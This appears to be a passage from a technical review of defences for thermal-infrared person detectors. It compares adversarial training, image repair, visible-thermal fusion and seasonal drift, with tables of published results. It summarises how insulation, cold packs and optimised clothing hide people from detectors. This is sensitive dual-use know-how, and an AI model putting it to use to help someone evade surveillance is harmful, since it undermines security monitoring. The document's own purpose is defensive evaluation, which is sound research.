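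On M³FD, MTD reduced clean accuracy by 15.8 to 21.0 points across the four main detectors, while SALC with KGAT reduced it by 2.8 to 7.7 points. SSD, an older detector, lost no clean accuracy when KGAT was combined with another robust design, scoring 71.6% against 71.3% with standard training. Random-patch training also left clean AP intact, so defending a detector does not always reduce its clean accuracy.

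When a box must overlap the true one by three quarters instead of half, SALC with KGAT scores 57.5% on clean images and the standard detector 56.3%. The defended detector's loss at the half-overlap threshold therefore seems to come from missing or mislabelling more objects rather than from drawing boxes poorly. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) found something similar in colour photographs, where adversarially trained detectors lost accuracy on clean images and their boxes held up better than their class labels. An operator who wants to know whether someone is at the fence would probably prefer a detector that misses fewer people, even if its boxes are less accurate.

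KGAT takes little more time than other adversarial training. Each pass through the M³FD training data took 325 seconds with SALC and KGAT, 313 with SALC alone and 307 with MTD, so 100 passes take about nine hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The trained detector runs at its usual speed.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how long standard training takes, but it must be much shorter than training with MTD. If MTD uses ten attack steps for each loss, the same number as in the tests, every image needs 20 extra forward and backward passes through the network before the detector trains on it.

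### Does the heat ranking explain the gain?

KGAT's overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared with all four main detectors. When Zhao and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 with three levels of deliberate error in the training boxes, KGAT's lead over SALC under the MTD attack stayed between 8 and 10 points. The average gain over SALC was smaller, at about three points, on EFLNet and InfMAE, two networks designed for infrared images.

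Attributing the gain to heat physics is harder. The theorem states that the weighted loss reduces ranking errors more than the ordinary loss does, but it offers little support for this attribution. Its proof assumes that a KGAT update improves the detection of high-contrast classes relative to others, which is close to assuming the result.

One result does favour the physical explanation for KGAT's gains. KGAT helped clearly on images whose classes keep a stable order and only slightly on images whose order varies. We would not expect this difference if KGAT simply gave extra practice on hard images, although stable images might also be easier to learn from for other reasons.

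The results on KAIST, however, suggest that the order of the classes is not the main source of the gain. Nearly every label in KAIST is a pedestrian, which leaves only people and background to rank, so $\rho$ can only be 1 or −1. If the order were the main source, most of the gain should disappear on KAIST. With SALC and YOLOv8, KGAT still raised the average over clean, attacked and corrupted images by 7.9 points there, compared with 8.3 on M³FD.

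The agreement weights may help simply by shortening the training steps. Once the detector ranks most images correctly, the weights on those images settle near 0.59, which shortens the steps by about 40%, a reduction the baselines did not get. Shorter steps can't be the whole explanation, because DINO also improved, and it was trained with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels such a change of scale. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 would remove the effect. Replacing the true rankings with shuffled ones would then show how much the heat knowledge contributes.

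The benefit of the stability weight is especially doubtful. Adding it to MTD and the agreement weight raised clean AP from 69.4% to 72.2%, although it changes an image's influence by less than 6%. In another test, Zhao and colleagues raised the exponent from 0.7 to 0.9, which changes the weight by about 1% at most, yet clean AP rose by 3.1 points. These differences may be chance variation between training runs, and the study reports no repeated runs that would show whether they are.

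### The patch test

The test closest to a real heat pattern used AIP, the attack with a single piece of insulating material. Zhao and colleagues took pedestrian images from FLIR-ADAS, 7,873 for training and 2,027 for testing. They attacked only people whom the detector had found with high confidence, so clean AP was 100% by construction. They placed the patches in stored images, although they describe the result as robustness to a physical attack.

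YOLOv8 with SALC and KGAT gave the best result, with an AP of 35.61% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.63%, meaning AIP still hid about two in three people. The ASR with SALC alone was 71.39%, so adding KGAT's heat knowledge reduced it by less than six points.

Lowering the confidence threshold would probably not recover most of the hidden people without also adding many false alarms. AP is almost equal to the share of people still detected (34.37%), and it would have been much higher if most of the missed people had kept low scores that ranked above the false alarms. This reasoning does not hold if the evaluation discarded low-scoring boxes before computing AP.

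Much of the weakness probably comes from how small the training changes are. In the street scene described earlier, a patch four degrees cooler than a coat is 41 grey levels below it, about five times the limit on the training changes. Those changes also leave the person's outline and most of the contrast in place. The training images therefore include slightly altered people, but none whose chest is missing from the picture.

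The heat ranking doesn't fill this gap, because KGAT uses the average heat of each class and AIP changes how heat is arranged within one person. If material with a grey value of 70 covers a fifth of each body, the people's average grey value drops from 160 to 142. That is still well above the cars at 110, so the ranking remains correct even though the shape the detector relies on is broken.

KGAT may also fail to account for the most important errors. When the true and predicted rankings contain different classes, the software compares only the classes they share, so the agreement weight does not reflect the error when the detector misses a class entirely. The low-confidence candidate boxes reduce this problem, but they cannot help if the detector proposes no person at all.

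### Why random patches looked so much better

A detector trained with random patches kept an AP of 0.913 under an attack of the same name. That is about two and a half times KGAT's score, but the two tests have little in common beyond the attack's name, so the ratio does not measure the relative strength of the two defenses.

| | Random-patch test | KGAT test |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 97 crops from CVC-14, one person in each | FLIR-ADAS street scenes, only people found with high confidence |
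| Training images | 1,169 from FLIR | 7,873 from FLIR-ADAS |
| Detector | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8, in its largest version |
| Training changes | Squares that can replace any grey value | Small changes to every pixel |
| AIP shapes | 97, apparently the same for every detector | Probably optimised against each detector |

The attack probably matters most, because shapes optimised against another detector are easier to withstand. Even the undefended YOLOv5 scored higher in the random-patch test, with an AP of 0.501, than the best KGAT detector did in its own test. Weaker shapes or easier images in the random-patch test would explain this, and both seem likely.

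There is still good reason to expect random patches to do better against AIP, since they teach the detector to recognise people who are partly covered. A fair comparison would train the same detector on the same FLIR images, once with random patches and once with KGAT, and optimise new AIP shapes against each version. A third run could combine the two methods by pasting random squares into the images before computing KGAT's small changes. If random patches account for the difference, the combined detector should do much better than KGAT alone.

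### Training on the heat pattern itself

A defender who knows which pattern to expect can train the detector on it, as Hu and colleagues did with the UPPA cold packs. On recorded street scenes from the MFNet dataset, this training reduced the attack success rate against YOLOv3 from 86.21% to 28.16%. The rate rose to 36.89% when they optimised the pattern again.

Hu and colleagues do not report clean AP after retraining, but the percentages suggest that the retrained detector found more people on clean images than the original did. The first percentage is consistent with 75 hidden people out of 87, and the other two with 29 and 38 out of 103, where the totals include only people detected before the attack. On these counts, the number of people still detected under attack rose from 12 to 65, even after the pattern had been optimised again.

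Some of that improvement may come from training on new scenes rather than on the cold packs. Hu and colleagues trained their original detectors on FLIR images, and they don't state which images they used for retraining. If those came from MFNet, the detector was also trained on a new kind of scene, which would explain the extra people it detected and could lower ASR by itself. Retraining a copy on clean MFNet images alone would separate the two effects.

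The result also covers only one family of patterns, because the second search could choose new curves and a new arrangement but still had to use dark blocks on the same grid. Nobody attacked the retrained detector with insulation, hot spots or a different search method. This kind of training suits a defender who has captured a coat and wants to recognise similar ones, but it should not replace training on varied patches.

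### Combining patches with small changes

*PBCAT*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, combines optimised patches with small changes to the whole image. It was developed and tested on visible-light images, but it addresses the gap that the AIP test revealed between training on faint changes and facing a strong local one.

During training, each labelled object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. The software chooses the patch's centre at random, usually near the middle of the object's box, so that the detector cannot use the patch to locate the box. Each side of the patch is 28% of the box's diagonal. For a person 60 pixels wide and 150 high, the side is about 46 pixels and the patch covers 23% of the box.

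The software then divides the square into 64 cells, measures how strongly the detector's loss responds to each, and keeps the more sensitive half. The complete change to the image is

$$\delta=\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\qquad |\delta_p|\le 64,\quad |\delta_g|\le 4$$

in grey levels out of 255. Here $\delta_p$ is the patch, the mask $M$ is 1 in the selected cells and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta_g$ is the change to the whole image.

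In the street scene, 64 levels correspond to about 6 °C, so a patch 4 °C cooler than a coat would fall within this limit but far outside the 8 levels used with KGAT.

Adversarial training can take about as much computation as ordinary training because each backward pass supplies both the gradient for improving the detector and the gradient for strengthening the attack. The software repeats this pass eight times on each batch. PBCAT also starts from a network already adversarially trained on colour images.

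The tests below used Faster R-CNN and attacks optimised against each defended detector. AdvPatch is a square patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothing. All figures are AP in per cent. The clean column uses the same photographs as the AdvPatch test.

| Training | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
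| AdvOD, a newer method with small changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

MTD gave almost no protection against AdvTexture, consistent with the weak AIP result on infrared images. PBCAT was much stronger against all three attacks and lowered clean AP by only 0.8 points. On a separate set of rendered images, PBCAT had a clean AP of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% for standard training.

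Neither the square patches nor the small changes work as well alone. Training on optimised square patches without the small changes gave an AP of only 35.4% under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the small changes raised this to 72.8%, and selecting the sensitive cells raised it to 77.6%. Larger squares did not help against large patterns. In a version with 16 cells, doubling the side of the square cut AP under AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because the training patches then obscured too much of the object.

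The protection also depends on the detector. With the transformer DN-DETR, PBCAT reached 56.8% under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, it reached 55.1% under AdvTexture and 26.0% under AdvCaT. A good result against one clothing pattern is therefore weak evidence that the same trained network will resist another.

PBCAT would need some changes to work on infrared images. Its patches may contain any texture, whereas insulation and cold packs produce a few nearly uniform areas. A defender could still select the sensitive cells but shift them all by the same amount, sometimes darker and sometimes brighter. The limit of 64 levels should be adjusted to the camera's gain settings, because a modest temperature difference can fill much of the grey scale in a scene with little thermal contrast. The starting network may also need adversarial training on thermal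 images, since the one PBCAT uses was trained on colour images.

The infrared version of PBCAT should then be tested against AIP and UPPA patterns optimised against it, alongside a detector trained with random patches on the same images. Random patches take much less computation, so PBCAT would justify the extra work only if it achieved clearly higher recall under attack at the same false alarm rate on clean images.

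## Cleaning the image or adding a second sensor

Retraining a detector requires its weights and labelled images, and an operator who bought it as a finished product may have neither. The operator can still clean each image before the detector processes it, or install a second camera and compare the two views.

### Simple filters

The simplest filters process every image the same way, without first detecting a patch. JPEG compression discards fine detail, spatial smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours, and bit squeezing reduces the number of grey levels. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the picture with as few changes in brightness as possible.

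These filters work best against faint, fine-grained disturbances, but heat patterns are distinct and coarse. In the street scene described earlier, a cool patch has a grey value of 143 and the coat around it 184. Reducing the image from 256 grey levels to 16 still leaves the patch three levels darker than the coat.

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* compares five simple filters with its own repair method, DIFFender, on thermal images. The researchers retrained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on 3,784 pedestrian pictures from the LLVIP dataset, then selected 128 pictures in which the detector found the person with high confidence. They attacked these with AIP, the single insulating shape, and with the unified adversarial patch (UAP), which is designed to fool both visible and thermal detectors. The patches covered about 15% of the target.

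The table gives the percentage of people missed at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The "clean" columns show how many people each filter hides when there is no patch.

| Filter | AIP, YOLOv3 | AIP, Faster R-CNN | UAP, YOLOv3 | UAP, Faster R-CNN | Clean, YOLOv3 | Clean, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel masking | 82.0 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
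| Bit squeezing | 82.8 | 82.8 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| JPEG compression | 83.6 | 85.9 | 62.5 | 74.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 83.6 | 85.9 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.4 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DIFFender | 14.8 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Four of the five simple filters barely affected AIP. JPEG compression lowered UAP's success by 27 points on YOLOv3 but by only four on Faster R-CNN, so a defender can't count on the same gain with another detector. Total variation minimisation helped more, but it still left about half to three quarters of the people hidden, and it made the detectors miss up to a tenth of people when there was no attack.

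### Masks that a network learns

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, placed a second network in front of the detector. For each pixel, this network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the pixel by that number. A value near 1 leaves the pixel alone and a value near 0 turns it black. Training solves

$$\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J\big(f_\theta(x_p\odot g_\xi(x_p)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

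where $x_p$ is the picture with patch $p$ in place, $g_\xi$ is the masking network with weights $\xi$, and the detector's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The attack algorithm has access to both networks in training and in the main tests, so the defence faces patches optimised to get past it.

The tests used colour photographs. With the detector's weights fixed, the defence raised YOLOv3's mean AP on COCO under a 30-step attack from 26.1% to 46.8% and barely changed clean AP. On INRIA's photographs of people, it raised AP under attack from 0.5% to 82.0% but lowered clean AP from 87.4% to 83.0%. Chiang and colleagues reached 89.4% under attack on INRIA, but only by also retraining the detector. The complete system took 24 milliseconds per image on INRIA, which is fast enough for live video, and 204 milliseconds on COCO.

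Smooth patches, which resemble heat patterns more closely, did not weaken this defence. After 100 attack steps, AP was 88.8% with ordinary patches and 89.0% with smooth ones. With a filter that searches for abrupt changes between pixels, AP fell from 73.3% with ordinary patches to 58.5% with smooth ones. However, the masking network was trained on both kinds of patch, and it sometimes masked too much of the scene or left part of a patch visible.

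Segment and Complete (SAC) also uses a masking network, but trains it to mark the patch itself, then blacks out the marked area. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC took 44 milliseconds per image and raised AP under attack from 30.74% to 60.88%, averaged over eleven detectors. It left AP on clean images unchanged, but adaptive attacks easily bypassed it.

Both methods have a problem with thermal images, where black usually means cold. Multiplying a pixel by a number no greater than 1 can dim a hot bulb until it matches the coat, but it can't brighten a cold pack. Blacking out the pack makes it look even colder. Hu and colleagues found that their cold-pack attack, UPPA, worked best when the blocks were black, so an accurate mask could turn a grey pack into the most effective version of the attack. Zheng and colleagues found that black filling worked better than grey on colour photographs,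 but that may not carry over to thermal images. A sensible filling for thermal images would be the average grey value of the surrounding clothing, with the masking network trained using that filling.

### Repair with a diffusion model

DIFFender replaces the patch with a picture of what might be underneath. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, both to find the patch and to paint over it.

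To find the patch, the software adds a large amount of noise to the image and removes it in a single step, once with a text prompt and once with an empty prompt. The two results differ most where the patch is, probably because the patch is unlike the natural images the generator was trained on. The software averages this difference over three attempts and turns it into a slightly enlarged mask. The generator then uses the full series of denoising steps to fill the masked area with new content.

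To adapt the repair to thermal images, the researchers learned a prompt token for "infrared" from ten thermal pictures, then tuned the prompts on eight attacked pictures. They added training losses for uneven temperature and for edges. Without these changes, YOLOv3 missed 42.2% of people in clean images and 47.7% under AIP, so the repair itself probably caused most of the misses.

The temperature loss is worth checking before rebuilding the method. As printed, it rises as the repaired image becomes more similar to the clean one, so minimizing it would favor poor repairs. The intended term is probably one minus the similarity.

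The infrared results are strong against attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence. AIP hid 108 of 128 people from YOLOv3 before the repair and 19 after it. But the repair also hid nine people when there was no patch, so it may have caused up to nine of the 19 remaining misses. All 128 pictures were easy for the undefended detector, so the repair could hide a larger share of people in ordinary pictures.

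The researchers also filmed people wearing UAP patches. Viewed from the front, repair lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 76.6% to 19.5%. At 30 degrees to the side, it lowered ASR from 53.9% to 28.9%. Without repair, the attack was weaker at an angle, but more people stayed hidden there after repair. Running the repair on footage of the same people without patches would show whether the repair itself causes the extra missed detections.

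None of the infrared tests used an adaptive attack. On colour photographs, the researchers attacked DIFFender with approximate gradients, and an image classifier kept 88.3% accuracy against one attack and 71.9% against another. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how well DIFFender would handle insulating shapes optimised to survive repair. An independent test would also be valuable, because the first author, Xingxing Wei, led the work on AIP and UAP too.

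DIFFender is too slow for many uses. Zheng and colleagues measured about 12 seconds per image, using a version they had partly rebuilt because the published code was incomplete. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 17 metres in that time. The DIFFender paper suggests running the quick search on every image and repainting only when it finds a patch. This saves time on ordinary images, but images with a detected patch, where a quick answer matters most, are still delayed.

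### Why UPPA survived repair

Hu and colleagues tested their cold packs against an older repair method that fills in a damaged area of an image from its surroundings. On street scenes from MFNet, the method lowered the attack success rate against YOLOv3 only from 86.21% to 66.09%. Adversarial training on the same pattern had lowered it far more.

The UPPA paper suggests that repair fails because the curved blocks are smooth and resemble natural variation in heat, with no fine texture to remove. Filling in the blocks may also damage heat contours that the detector needs. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because AIP is also a uniform cool shape, and DIFFender removed most of its effect. Repair may also have failed on UPPA because its blocks are spread over more of the torso, or because the repair method was much simpler than DIFFender. Running DIFFender on UPPA images would help separate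 these explanations.

Even the 20-point drop may overstate what the repair achieved. The rate without repair corresponds to the 75 hidden people out of 87 worked out earlier, and the rate with repair is consistent with 76 out of 115. If so, the repair did not reduce the number of hidden people, and the rate fell because the total number of people grew. Hu and colleagues do not explain why the total might have changed.

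The method is "non-blind" inpainting, which normally means the software is given the area to fill in advance. If that was the case here, finding the patch was not the main difficulty.

### The heat under the patch is missing

When insulation covers a chest, the thermal image contains the temperature of the insulation and nothing about the warm skin beneath it. In simplified form, a repaired image is

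$$x_r = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot G\big((1-M)\odot x,\,M\big)$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, and $G$ is the generator. The painted part depends only on the pixels outside the mask and on what the generator learned in training.

If a patch covers a person from neck to knee, the image outside the mask shows one warm spot above and two below. A lamp above two warm pipes might look much the same. The generator has to fill in a body in both cases or in neither, so it either misses the person or creates a false alarm. A small patch leaves enough of the outline visible that there is much less doubt about what it covers, which is probably why repair works well there.

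Repair therefore uses general knowledge of what people look like to turn an unfamiliar image into one the existing detector can handle, without adding new information about the person. Training with random patches teaches the detector to make the same inference directly, without the delay. An operator who can retrain the detector should try that first and keep repair for detectors whose weights they can't change.

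### What a second camera can reveal

A visible-light camera adds information. An insulated coat that breaks up a person's heat outline may look like any other coat in daylight, so the visible detector finds a person where the thermal detector finds none. A heated decoy may produce the opposite result. Disagreement between the detectors is only a reason to look more closely, because a poster of a person, a window that blocks long-wave radiation or a badly aligned camera can also cause it.

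A second infrared camera in the mid-wave band is less useful against coats and cold packs. These change the surface's actual temperature, so both cameras record a cool area. Low-emissivity film is easier to detect because it reflects its surroundings, and in daylight a mid-wave camera also picks up reflected sunlight. The film may then look bright in one band and dark in the other. A defender would have to test this with the specific film and cameras.

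How the system combines the bands matters as much as which cameras it uses. Early fusion merges the images, mid fusion merges the features a network extracts from them, and late fusion merges the finished detections. The operator can also run two separate detectors and raise an alarm if either finds a person.

An attack on one band can still make a fused detector miss a person. Suppose the visible detector gives a person a confidence of 0.9 and a heat pattern lowers the thermal confidence to 0.05. If late fusion multiplies the odds, the combined confidence is only 0.32, which is below a detection threshold of 0.5. Taking the higher of the two scores keeps the person at 0.9, but it also keeps the false alarms of both detectors.

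Early and mid fusion have no such simple rule, because training determines how much the network relies on each band. A defender can test this reliance by pasting heat patterns into the thermal image alone and measuring recall, then doing the same with an attack on the visible image alone.

### Clothing that hides a person in both bands

An attacker who expects two cameras can try to fool both. The first physical attempt combined bulbs with printed paper. A later design laid transparent low-emissivity film over printed fabric, but the film blocked 30% of the light and dulled the print. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colour to control both images, because a patch's colour affects how much heat it absorbs. If the heat comes from sunlight, the patch's thermal pattern should fade in shade or at night.

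The strongest evidence comes from Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They divided a shirt and trousers into cells 25 millimetres wide, each carrying either a printed colour or aluminium film, so the film never covers the print. They optimised both patterns together on a three-dimensional model, with full access to the detectors.

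Five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and the cameras recorded them from all sides. The table gives the percentage of people missed in 5,220 image pairs at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

| Detector | Plain clothing | Random pattern | UAP patch | Optimised clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 33.4 | 73.5 |
| Mid fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 33.3 | 76.5 |
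| Late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 27.6 | 79.2 |
| YOLOv11, visible image only | 9.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 | 61.2 |
| YOLOv11, thermal image only | 11.6 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 64.4 |

Random clothing hid people barely better than plain clothing, so almost all of the effect came from the optimisation. The optimised clothing hid 99.6% of people on average in simulation and 71.0% in front of the cameras.

Fusion did not protect these detectors. All three fused systems missed more people than either YOLOv11 detector alone. They also missed more people in plain clothing, so part of the difference comes from the detectors themselves. Training the same detector with and without fusion would be a fairer test.

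The two YOLOv11 results also limit how often a system would fail if it raised an alarm whenever either detector found a person. It would fail only when both detectors missed, which, with miss rates of 61.2% and 64.4%, would happen in between 25.6% and 61.2% of images. Even at the upper limit, the pair would miss fewer people than any of the fused systems did. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 39%, but clothing optimised against both bands probably makes them coincide more often.

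Keeping the fusion method secret gives limited protection. In simulation, clothing optimised on one fused system hid at most 1.0% of people from the YOLOv11 pair, but 48.6% to 91.8% from a pair of Deformable DETR detectors. When Zhu and colleagues optimised one pattern against all four kinds of system, it hid 76.4% to 99.0% of people from four systems not used in the optimisation.

They also tried eight defences, including JPEG compression, bit squeezing, adversarial training and three methods designed to protect object detectors from adversarial patches. The attack success rate stayed at 70% or more with each. Combining a second camera with an ordinary filter may therefore not stop an attack that neither stops alone.

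### Darkness and smoke

The visible cross-check works best in daylight and clear air, but many operators buy thermal cameras for darkness and smoke. Without light, the visible image contains almost nothing, and smoke scatters visible light more strongly than long-wave infrared. A heat pattern that fools only the thermal camera may then be enough, and an attacker can wait for night. The clothing tests ran from morning to nightfall, so they don't show how the fused systems behave in full darkness.

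The software must also treat a dark visible image as missing evidence. If it counts the lack of a visible detection as evidence against the thermal one, adding the visible camera makes the system worse at night. A lamp lets the visible camera check thermal detections in darkness within the range of the beam, but in smoke much of the light scatters back into the lens. A second infrared camera works without light but is still vulnerable to insulation and cold packs.

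A defender can measure how much protection remains without a usable visible image by replacing that image with a black frame and repeating the test with heat patterns. The defender should then test on recorded night scenes and smoke, because real dark images contain noise and stray lights that a black frame lacks. If the fused detector finds fewer people in these tests than the thermal detector alone, the system should switch to the thermal detector whenever the visible image is too poor to use.

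## Whether the defence holds at other temperatures

A heat pattern keeps its shape when the weather changes, but its contrast with the wearer and the background can shrink, grow or reverse. A detector trained to handle dark patches in March may therefore encounter bright ones in July.

### One patch, several appearances

If the surfaces are ideal emitters, the fourth-power law implies that skin at 34 °C emits about 505 watts per square metre, a cold pack at 24 °C about 442, a wall at 15 °C about 391 and the same wall at 30 °C about 479. The pack is therefore 51 watts per square metre brighter than the cool wall and 37 darker than the warm one, but it is 63 darker than the skin in both cases.

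Automatic gain control then changes how large these differences look. The grey values below are for a camera that maps the lowest radiation in the frame to 0 and the highest to 255.

| Scene | Wall | Cold pack | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at 15 °C | 0 | 115 | 255 |
| Wall at 30 °C | 150 | 0 | 255 |
| Wall at 30 °C, with a sunlit road at 50 °C in view | 53 | 0 | 91 |

The hot road removes almost two thirds of the contrast between pack and skin. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cameras that scale each picture between its coldest and warmest radiation from cameras that tie grey values to actual temperatures. The second kind costs much more and can lose detail when everything in view has a similar temperature. It would keep the pack's grey value constant, but not that of the wall behind it.

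Most of a pedestrian's visible surface is clothing, whose outer temperature depends on the skin, the air, the wind and the sun. A simple heat balance gives

$$T_{\text{surf}} = T_{\text{air}}+\frac{(T_{\text{skin}}-T_{\text{air}})/R_c+Q}{1/R_a+1/R_c}$$

where $R_c$ is the thermal resistance of the clothing, $R_a$ is that of the thin layer of air outside it, and $Q$ is the sunlight that the surface absorbs. Wind lowers $R_a$. The table uses round numbers, with skin at 34 °C, a coat of 0.15 m²K/W and hidden insulation that adds 0.30. The air layer has a resistance of 0.10 in still air and 0.04 in wind, and $Q$ is 300 watts per square metre in the sun.

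| Weather | Coat | Coat over insulation | Insulated area compared with coat | Pack at 24 °C compared with coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, still, no sun | 16.6 °C | 10.3 °C | 6.3 °C cooler | 7.4 °C warmer |
| 5 °C, windy, no sun | 11.1 °C | 7.4 °C | 3.7 °C cooler | 12.9 °C warmer |
| 28 °C, still, no sun | 30.4 °C | 29.1 °C | 1.3 °C cooler | 6.4 °C cooler |
| 28 °C, still, sunny | 48.4 °C | 53.6 °C | 5.2 °C warmer | 24.4 °C cooler |

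Insulation nearly disappears from the thermal image on a warm, overcast day because there is little body heat to block. In the sun it can look bright, because it stops the outer fabric from passing solar heat inwards. The cold pack changes in the opposite direction, from bright in winter to dark in summer. A real pack would drift towards the temperature of its surroundings, so the last column shows the largest contrast to expect.

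An attack may still work after such a reversal. Hu and colleagues varied scale, position, sensor noise and the folds of the cloth when they optimised their cold packs, but not the weather. Even so, white versions of the blocks hid about half of the people in stored images.

Random-patch training prepares a detector for both signs of contrast to some extent, because an inverted patch turns a bright coat dark and a dark coat bright. But inversion barely changes a mid-grey coat, since a grey value of 130 becomes 125. If people often appear mid-grey on warm days, uniform squares of random grey would be a safer choice for training images from those days.

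### When the target matches the background

Thermal crossover occurs when a target and its background reach the same apparent temperature, so the camera receives equal radiation from both. A wall may warm past a person's coat in the morning and cool below it in the evening. Crossover is often partial in people, because the coat may blend into the wall while the face still stands out.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) measured how an unattacked detector performs with and without crossover, although their targets were drones. They used CST Anti-UAV, a long-wave infrared dataset with crossover labelled in each frame. They trained YOLOv8 from scratch on 120 sequences and tested it on 60 others. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector missed 37.7% of drones without crossover and 65.3% with it. Average precision (AP), with a required overlap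 of only 25%, fell from 0.887 to 0.666.

The detector missed 53.7% of drones overall, which implies that about 58% of the test drones were in crossover and that these accounted for about 70% of the misses. Crossover affects more than half of the labelled drones in the whole collection, so the detector had presumably trained on many examples of it, but it still often missed drones in crossover.

Lenhard and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of crossover from that of other properties of the drones and their surroundings. The same detector reached an AP of 0.999 over water and 0.986 against the sky, but only 0.573 in front of buildings, where crossover may also be more common. Many of the drones were also tiny, with hardly any outline to recognise once the contrast had gone. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for a person ten metres away.

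Lowering the confidence threshold in such weather would recover some targets but also produce more false detections. A smaller version of YOLOv8 missed only 41.9% of drones overall, but 36.7% of its detections were false, compared with 3.0% for the larger version. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the lower miss rate to a more permissive operating point, not to better detection.

They also show a sequence in which the image contrast shifts abruptly, apparently because of gain control, and the detector loses a drone that remains visible. This is only one example, but it shows why a defender should save the frames before and after a missed detection, since the camera may have changed the grey scale while the target's temperature stayed the same.

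The attack success rate is especially misleading during crossover, because it leaves out people the detector missed even without the attack, and there are more of them during crossover. Recall over everyone in view includes both these misses and the ones the attack causes.

Training cannot restore the missing thermal contrast, just as it cannot with a thermal net. A visible-light camera can help on a hot afternoon, but it helps less at dawn or dusk.

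### What the seasons do to an unattacked detector

The best evidence on people comes from a harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (*Seasons in Drift*, 2021) recorded it with one fixed long-wave camera from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021. They kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, 298 hours in total, and matched the clips with weather readings taken every ten minutes. In some of their images, the relative brightness of people and background reverses between seasons.

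Johansen and colleagues used an extended version of this collection for a competition in 2022. Entrants trained their detectors on the coldest day of the recordings, the week around it or all of February, then ran them on other months. The organisers chose cold weather for training because objects vary least in appearance then. Their baseline was an ordinary YOLOv5.

The scores below are mean AP over people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. They are averaged over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%, so they are much lower than AP at 50% overlap alone. The temperatures are monthly averages from the original collection.

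| Month | Average temperature | Baseline, trained on one day | Baseline, trained on February | Winner, trained on one day | Winner, trained on February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.5 °C | 0.155 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.414 |
| March | 3.8 °C | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| April | 4.5 °C | 0.115 | 0.204 | 0.307 | 0.341 |
| May | 10.7 °C | 0.067 | 0.156 | 0.267 | 0.303 |
| June | 16.4 °C | 0.056 | 0.154 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
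| July | 12.9 °C | 0.064 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.257 |
| August | 16.9 °C | 0.084 | 0.194 | 0.283 | 0.311 |
| September | Not given | 0.044 | 0.183 | 0.296 | 0.478 |

The baseline trained on one day lost 64% of its January score by June. Even the winner trained on all of February lost 38% between January and July. Over the seven months with a known average temperature, the correlation between temperature and score is about −0.90 for the baseline and −0.85 for the winner.

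Temperature can't be the whole explanation. July was cooler than June and August, yet the winner did worse in July. In September, which is not a cold month in Denmark, the February-trained winner had its best score and the day-trained baseline had its worst. Some of this variation may come from how the score weights rare classes. Motorcycles make up about 0.5% of the labels but count for a quarter of the mean wherever they appear, so a few easy or difficult motorcycles could change a month's score considerably. Separate AP figures for people would show whether this happened.

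More data from the same cold weather did little for the winner in summer. Training it on the whole of February instead of one day raised its June, July and August scores by less than 0.03 each, compared with 0.109 for January. September was again the exception, with a gain of 0.182. Johansen and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images matters much more than their number. The same probably applies to a defence, so training on ten thousand patched images from one winter could give little protection in summer.

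Nikolov and colleagues found that performance was linked most closely to temperature and humidity, followed by whether it was day or night and how busy the scene was. Wind and precipitation made no difference. This finding comes from ordinary scenes and may not apply to heat patterns, since wind weakens insulation patterns according to the heat balance above.

As a remedy, they also tried detecting when the images had drifted away from the training data, then collecting new images and retraining. This improved later results by 25% on average over six models. Only two of the six were object detectors, so the gain for a person detector could be larger or smaller. An operator who retrains a defended detector this way should also add random or optimised patches to the new images, then attack the detector again. Otherwise the update may improve clean detection in summer but weaken the protection.

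The Aalborg recordings provide no evidence about hot weather, because no monthly average temperature exceeded 17 °C. About 97% of the labelled people also covered less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a patch on them would be hard to resolve.

### How KGAT's ranking reacts to weather

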